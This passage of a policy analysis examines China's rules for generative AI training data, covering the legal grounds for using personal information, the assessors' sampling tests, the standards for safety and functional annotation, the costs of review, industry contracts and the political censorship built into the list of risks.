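Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) lists seven grounds for using personal information: consent; contracts and staff management; legal duties; emergencies; news reporting in the public interest; information that is already public; and other cases in laws and administrative regulations. Unlike European law, the PIPL has no general ground for a company's "legitimate interests". A provider that crawls the web can't rely on an emergency or on a contract with the people whose information it collects, so in practice it needs their consent or the public information ground.

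Under Articles 13 and 27, a provider may make reasonable use of information that people have published themselves or that someone else has lawfully made public. It must stop if the person clearly refuses, and it needs consent if the use has a major impact on the person's rights and interests. The Opinions apply this rule to AI. According to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), training on lawfully public information within reasonable limits is generally not an infringement if the person hasn't refused.

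This covers a professor's staff page or a minister's speech, but not a leaked customer list, which was made public unlawfully. A crawler can't easily distinguish lawful from unlawful disclosure, for example when someone reposts another person's phone number on a forum. The right to refuse protects people only if the provider discloses its data collection and answers requests. The Training Data Specification helps a little by requiring a deletion policy and a deadline for removing personal information on request. The Opinions guide courts in civil cases and don't bind the CAC, but a provider can reasonably cite them in its assessment report.

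Protection is stricter for voices. Using someone's voice as training material without consent and then generating a recognisable imitation of it infringes that person's rights.

Sensitive information includes biometric data, health records, bank accounts, a person's movements and anything about children under 14. Read together with Article 13, Article 29 requires separate consent for this information when the provider relies on consent, so a general click on "I agree" isn't enough. The Basic Requirements likewise accept separate consent or another legal ground. But sensitive information can seriously harm the person if it spreads, so the exception for a major impact is more likely to apply. A provider would be wise to remove health records from its training data even when they come from public pages.

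### Training on what users type

Providers can ask users directly for permission to train on their messages. Under the Basic Requirements, users must be able to turn off training on their input, and the method must be convenient. If the method is a menu option, it should take at most four clicks to reach from the main screen. The provider must also tell users prominently whether it is collecting their input and how to turn collection off. The assessor turns collection off and checks that the status changes.

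A change in the setting's status doesn't prove that the provider has stopped collecting messages. The standard also doesn't specify whether the setting must be off by default or what happens to messages already collected. Article 47 of the PIPL requires deletion when someone withdraws consent, so a provider that relied on consent can't safely assume that the setting affects only future messages.

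Users cannot consent for other people. Someone who pastes a colleague's medical report into a chatbot may authorise training on the question but not on the report. The provider still has to check messages for other people's personal information, even when the user has agreed to training.

### Where the texts disagree

The rules on personal information differ in one important respect.

| Text | What the provider needs | What the assessor looks for |
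|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, Article 7 | Consent or another legal ground | No test |
| Basic Requirements | Consent or another legal ground | Consent or another legal ground |
| Training Data Specification, pre-training | Consent or another legal ground | Authorisation records |
| Training Data Specification, fine-tuning | Authorisation for personal information left after filtering | Authorisation for the information left |

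CSET's translation of clause 4.2.3 of the Basic Requirements adds a further difference that isn't in the Chinese original. It requires providers to obtain consent "and" comply with other circumstances in the law, which would make consent compulsory every time. The Chinese word is 或者 ("or"), which CSET translates correctly in the assessment appendix.

The Training Data Specification lets a provider rely on any legal ground for pre-training data, but the only evidence its assessment clause calls for is authorisation records, which a provider that used lawfully public information doesn't have. Nearly every web corpus would fail if the clause were applied literally. A recommended standard can't take away a ground that the PIPL grants, so the provider has the better argument. It should state in its report which ground it relies on and keep evidence that the information was public, such as the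 page's address and the date of collection.

The duty itself requires authorisation for fine-tuning data. The same legal argument applies, but because fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pre-training corpora, removing the personal information will often be easier than arguing with a reviewer.

### The 4,000-item test

Under the Basic Requirements, the assessor draws at least 1,000 items, or 10 percent, from the data that contain personal information and checks that each has consent or another legal ground. The assessor also draws at least 4,000 items from the whole corpus and checks the legal ground for any personal information in them. Matching tests apply to sensitive information. A single failure in any sample means the provider doesn't comply.

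If a share *p* of the corpus contains personal information without a legal ground, the chance of passing the 4,000-item test is (1 − *p*)^4000. At 0.1 percent, the sample would contain four such items on average, and the corpus would pass about 1.8 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of passing, fewer than about 1 item in 78,000 can contain such information, which is a far stricter requirement than the general content check.

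The 1,000-item test is even harder when less than a quarter of the corpus contains personal information, because every item in its sample then counts. But it can only draw on items the provider has already identified, while the larger sample may also catch items the provider's software missed.

Suppose that 10 percent of a provider's items contain personal information. If the public information ground covers 99 percent of these, 0.1 percent of the corpus still lacks a ground, and the provider will almost certainly fail. The result is the same if it relies only on software that cleans 99 percent of the items with personal information. If it uses both, and the software cleans 99 percent of the items that the ground doesn't cover, only 1 item in 100,000 still contains personal information without a ground. The corpus then passes the 4,000-item test about 96 percent of the time and the 1,000-item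 test about 90 percent of the time.

The Training Data Specification recommends de-identification, for example replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. Cleaning has to go further, because such data are still personal information under the PIPL, since someone with the key can restore the names. Only anonymised data, which nobody can trace back to a person, fall outside the law. Software can find and delete phone and identity card numbers fairly reliably because they have a fixed format. A story about an unnamed teacher in a named village is much harder to anonymise. A provider also can't delete every name, because its model would then have no information about politicians, writers or athletes.

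The outcome also depends on how the assessor reads the law. An assessor who accepts ordinary public web pages as lawfully public might find no failures, while one who insists on consent might find hundreds in the same sample. The standard doesn't specify what evidence is enough to show that information was lawfully public.

### Can anyone get permission from the whole web?

Critics argue that nobody can obtain licences and consent from millions of people. Ma and colleagues point to the high communication costs of asking each copyright owner separately, but add that weakening copyright for this reason would defeat the purpose of copyright. In *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou and Zhang (2025) find more broadly that many provisions of the Interim Measures are too general for providers and enforcement authorities to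 apply easily without further standards.

The critics are right about individual permission. Researchers estimated that pages about a single adult performer made up 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's training data. If the same were true of a Chinese corpus, a sample of 4,000 items would contain about 20 related to that performer. If consent were the only accepted ground for using those items and the performer had not given it, they alone would cause the corpus to fail.

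For personal information, though, the law doesn't require individual permission in every case. The public information ground covers material that people have chosen to publish, and a provider can delete much of the rest. Copyright is the harder problem because Article 24 has no similar ground for published works. A provider can buy licences from large publishers and use openly licensed text, but it can't trace the author of every forum post. The assessment requires a policy, a person in charge and records of the main risks, but not the tracing of every author. A company can meet these requirements without knowing whether a court would find its training lawful.

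CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the Basic Requirements, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in Chinese AI. In its introduction, CSET describes the standard as barring personal information and copyrighted works unless the developer has explicit permission. The Chinese text is less strict, since it accepts other legal grounds for using personal information and forbids infringement rather than all unlicensed use.

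The doubt is still reasonable for the zero-failure tests. A provider must reassess itself after every important model update, and a company in a hurry has little reason to search hard for the one item in 78,000 that would make it fail. Most providers do their own assessments, so they also decide whether a questionable page was lawfully public. To check that decision, a regulator would have to request the sampled items and read them.

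## Annotating the data and checking the annotators

A model trained only on filtered text doesn't reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers train it to do both with annotated data, a much smaller set of labelled examples. The Annotation Specification (SAMR and SAC, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification*, 2025) contains the detailed rules for this work, and the Basic Requirements contain a shorter version.

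### What counts as annotation

Annotation here means adding labels, categories or other information to data, based on responses to prompts. A prompt is what a user might type, and a response is the answer the model should learn from. An annotator can write a response, or score or rank several responses to the same prompt. Training on rankings makes the model less likely to produce answers like the low-ranked ones. Machine-made annotation counts too, as it does under Article 8, so a company can't avoid the rules by having another model write the answers.

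Functional annotation trains a model to do tasks. In the Annotation Specification's example, a traveller asks about Beijing. The good response describes the city's history and sights, while the bad one recommends Nanjing instead.

Safety annotation teaches a model to respond safely to risky prompts, such as a request for help downloading pirated software. The acceptable response refuses to help, explains that such downloads are illegal in China, and suggests buying the software or using a free legal alternative. The unacceptable response gives download addresses, while mentioning the money saved and warning about viruses.

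Functional and safety data need separate rules because safety data has to include examples of the listed risks, which functional data must not contain. A safety item needs a risky prompt, and a ranking also needs a harmful answer for the model to learn to avoid. Under the functional rules, an annotator would have to discard the piracy example.

The line between safety and functional annotation is less clear for factual mistakes. The standard's other safety example pairs a question about building a perpetual motion machine with a bad response that gives design steps. A provider could just as well treat this as a matter of accuracy. The choice affects the cost, because people must review every safety item but only a sample of the functional ones.

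### Writing the rules and training the annotators

The organiser of the annotation, which may be the provider or a contractor, first writes the rules. The rules must cover the aims, data formats, methods and quality measures for both annotation and review. Functional rules must include good and bad examples and a way to recognise risky content, while safety rules must include sample responses to risky prompts. Both sets of rules must also include methods for finding mistakes and a plan for security incidents.

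Annotators then take training on the law, the rules, the tools, typical risks, and how to check and protect the data. Only those who pass a test may start work. They must retrain and retake the test periodically and whenever the rules change significantly. Those who fail lose their authorisation, at least temporarily. Neither standard sets a minimum number of training hours or a pass mark, so a provider could comply with a very easy test.

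The Annotation Specification divides the work among four roles:

- the executor produces the annotation
- the reviewer checks its quality and safety
- the arbitrator decides when annotators disagree
- the supervisor spot-checks everyone's work and deals with security risks

One person must not both execute and review the same task. The April 2024 draft, SAMR and SAC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), barred anyone from holding more than one role in a task. Under the final text, a reviewer can also be the supervisor, which helps small teams but leaves that person supervising their own reviews.

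The organiser must also secure the annotation platform, assess it regularly for vulnerabilities and log who did what and when. Annotators who work together in one place need a separate area with controlled entry, while those who work elsewhere need secure devices and connections. Anyone who leaves or is no longer authorised must lose access to the tools and data.

### Checking the batches

Chinese standards use 应 ("shall") for requirements and 宜 ("should") for recommendations, so a provider can ignore a "should" and still comply. The main thresholds include both requirements and recommendations.

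| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| Spot-check every functional batch by hand | Shall |
| Redo inaccurate functional content; discard the whole batch if it contains illegal and unhealthy information | Shall |
| Have at least one reviewer approve every safety item | Shall |
| Discard a safety batch if more than 5 percent fails | Shall |
| Cover the main listed risks in the safety data | Shall |
| Include at least 200 safety items for each listed risk | Should |
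| Make safety items at least 3 percent of all annotated items | Should |
| Store safety data separately | Should |

For inaccurate functional content, SAMR and SAC's Basic Requirements are stricter than the Annotation Specification, because they call for redoing the whole batch.

Checkers look at whether a response fits the prompt, is accurate and reads well. They also look for answers to unanswerable questions, because such answers might teach a model to invent facts. For each correction, the organiser records the old and new content, who wrote each version and when. Someone then has to check the corrected version.

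Neither standard sets a sample size for the functional spot check. Suppose that 10 items in a batch of 10,000 contain illegal content. A check of 100 random items will find at least one about 10 percent of the time, and a check of 1,000 about 65 percent. The organiser loses the entire batch if the check finds any illegal content, so it has a reason to check as few items as possible. Smaller batches would reduce this problem, since the organiser would lose less work each time.

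The safety limit creates a similar incentive. In a batch of 300, the sixteenth rejection pushes the failure rate above 5 percent and voids the batch. The reviewer may work for the same contractor as the executor, and that contractor has to replace the discarded work.

The wording of this limit is also ambiguous. It compares the failures with the "total" amount of safety data, which could mean all of a provider's safety data or only the batch. The limit only makes sense if it means the batch. Otherwise, a provider with 6,200 safety items would need 311 failures to exceed the limit, and a batch of 300 would pass even if every item failed.

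### How many safety items a provider needs

If each item covers one risk, 200 items for each of the 31 listed risks come to 6,200. This is 3 percent of about 207,000, so in larger datasets the 3 percent share is more than 6,200 items. A provider with 500,000 annotated items should have 15,000 safety items, or about 484 per risk if it divides them evenly. The 2024 draft recommended that safety items make up 30 percent of fine-tuning annotation, which would have meant 150,000 for this provider.

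As a rough estimate, if each item takes two minutes, reviewing 15,000 items takes 500 hours, or about 83 working days for one person reviewing six hours a day. Paid annotators in *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) received 20 yuan an hour. At that rate, the review would cost 10,000 yuan in wages, or 25,000 yuan at five minutes per item. Lawyers or doctors would cost several times more, and long videos would take longer to review. Writing the items, training the reviewers and redoing failed batches would add to the cost.

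Some developers use far more safety data than the minimum. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 106,000 prompts with model-generated responses labelled safe or unsafe, and 66,000 pairs of responses for teaching helpfulness. DeepSeek also used about 800,000 other training samples. If all of these count as annotated items, safety items make up about 11 percent. Reviewing 106,000 items at two minutes each would take ten people about 59 working days. A large company can manage that, but having to review a new set of that size for each update might cause delays.

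### The papers an assessor reads

The assessor mostly works from documents.

| Papers | Faults they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Annotation rules | The same rules for functional and safety data; no quality measures; no examples of risky content |
| Training and test records | An annotator who never passed the test; no retraining after a major rule change |
| At least 10 sets of task assignments and logs | One person executing and reviewing the same task |
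| Functional batch records | No manual spot check; a batch kept after someone found illegal content |
| Safety review records | An item without a reviewer's approval; a batch kept with more than 5 percent failures |
| Platform logs and account lists | Missing entries; a former annotator who still has access |

Ten sets of task logs is a small sample. If the same person annotated and reviewed the data in 10 percent of tasks, ten randomly chosen sets would include no such task about 35 percent of the time. But a provider can easily prevent this by setting up its platform so that nobody can open their own work for review.

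The records can't show how carefully someone reviewed an item. Timestamps help a little, because a reviewer who approved 2,000 items in an hour can't have read them properly, but neither standard sets a maximum review speed or tells the assessor to look for one. The 2024 draft had assessors question randomly chosen annotators, which would have shown whether they understood the rules, but the final text replaced this with a review of training and test records.

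The assessment is also looser than the thresholds suggest. Under the Annotation Specification, the assessor checks what share of the annotated data is safety data, but the share doesn't have to reach 3 percent to pass. The assessment clause doesn't mention the 200 items per risk. In the Basic Requirements, separate storage is optional, and so is covering all 31 risks in the safety rules. A provider that falls short on any of these can still pass, though a provincial office may expect more.

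### Human review of model-written data

Requiring a person to approve each item reduces the savings from having one model write the fine-tuning data and another check it, but the requirement applies only to safety items. For functional data, the Annotation Specification lets software check the results as long as people sample them afterwards. In the 500,000-item example, people have to review 15,000 items in full. Reviewing all 500,000 would take about 16,700 hours.

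Recent research suggests that human review still catches errors in safety data. *CHILLGuard* (2026) used a jury of several models to label Chinese prompts by risk, using 31 risks in five groups, the same numbers as in the Basic Requirements. Three people experienced in checking Chinese internet content then labelled prompts independently, and the jury agreed with their consensus 86.4 percent of the time. The paper presents this as close to expert reliability, but the remaining 13.6 percent is well above the 5 percent limit for a safety batch. Some disagreements may be harmless, such as a prompt filed under the wrong kind of discrimination. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested models against Chinese content rules using model judges that learn from human feedback, and concluded that expert validation was still necessary.

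At the minimum amounts, the cost argument against full review is weak. A better criticism is that the rule makes additional safety data relatively expensive. A provider that goes from 15,000 to 100,000 safety items has to pay for 85,000 more reviews, while extra functional items need only a spot check. It may stop at 3 percent even when its model would benefit from more safety data.

### How companies and contractors apply the rules

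There is little public evidence of how well companies follow the annotation rules, and most of it comes from the industry.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, surveyed the sector with a China Telecom subsidiary in *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025). It found that people still did most annotation and that leading companies combined cross-checks with AI quality checks. Seven cities with state-backed annotation bases had 58,000 annotators. Companies increasingly mixed their own staff with crowdsourced workers, whose skill and care varied widely. The rules on training records and secure devices are probably harder for these companies to follow than for a company with a single office. CAICT recommended closer supervision and inspection to make sure companies apply annotation standards. Its report appeared in August 2025, three months before the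 Annotation Specification took effect, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

Contractors have begun to turn the rules into contract terms. *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), a draft guideline from the trade association 中国电子商会, cites the Annotation Specification and includes a model contract. Under that contract, the contractor must keep logs for two years, show them to the client on request, and get the client's consent before subcontracting. The client can end the contract if more than 1 percent of the annotations are fake. These terms help a provider because it must produce the records for its filing even when another company did the work.

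The guideline also supplies the missing sample sizes. Every item gets a basic completeness check. A second check covers at least 30 percent of the most sensitive data and 15 percent of the middle category, and a final check covers at least 5 percent. In the earlier example of 10 illegal items in a batch of 10,000, a 15 percent sample would include at least one about 80 percent of the time. But the guideline gives no figure for the second check on public text without personal information, which may be most of the data a general chatbot needs.

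The guideline's explanatory note lists the annotation companies Appen and Testin and the technology company Ant Group among the drafters. It describes unclear data sources, uncontrolled annotation quality and privacy leaks as long-standing problems in the industry. The drafters had a reason to stress the need for their guideline, but they were also describing their own business. A model contract shows what companies think they should promise each other, but it is weak evidence of whether their reviewers read each safety item.

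### Political censorship

CSET repeats its warning that "safety" includes political censorship with its translation of the 2024 annotation draft. The final standard uses the Basic Requirements' list of risks, which includes inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity. Three of the 31 risks are mainly political and, at 200 items each, account for 600 of the 6,200 recommended items, though broader categories such as "false and harmful information" can also cover political speech.

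Annotation can shape a model's political answers more directly than filtering, which only removes text. The Annotation Specification calls for "positive guidance" (正向引导) in responses to risky prompts, so annotators also write the answers the model should give. Under the output tests in the Basic Requirements, a model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of ordinary questions, and the question bank must include China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A provider therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every question about politics, and has to teach it answers that reviewers will accept.

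Much of the list isn't political. The same procedures train a model not to leak private information, defame people or discriminate by sex or age. Separate reviewers and good logs would improve safety data in any country, but they also make censorship more consistent. A provider can't cover only the risks to users, because covering the main listed risks is a requirement ("shall").

The duty to be accurate does not protect truthful political content. If a spot check finds an accurate account of a forbidden political event, the organiser has to discard the batch, whereas a wrong date in a functional batch has to be corrected. An annotator who is unsure whether a true sentence is allowed will usually find it safer to leave it out.
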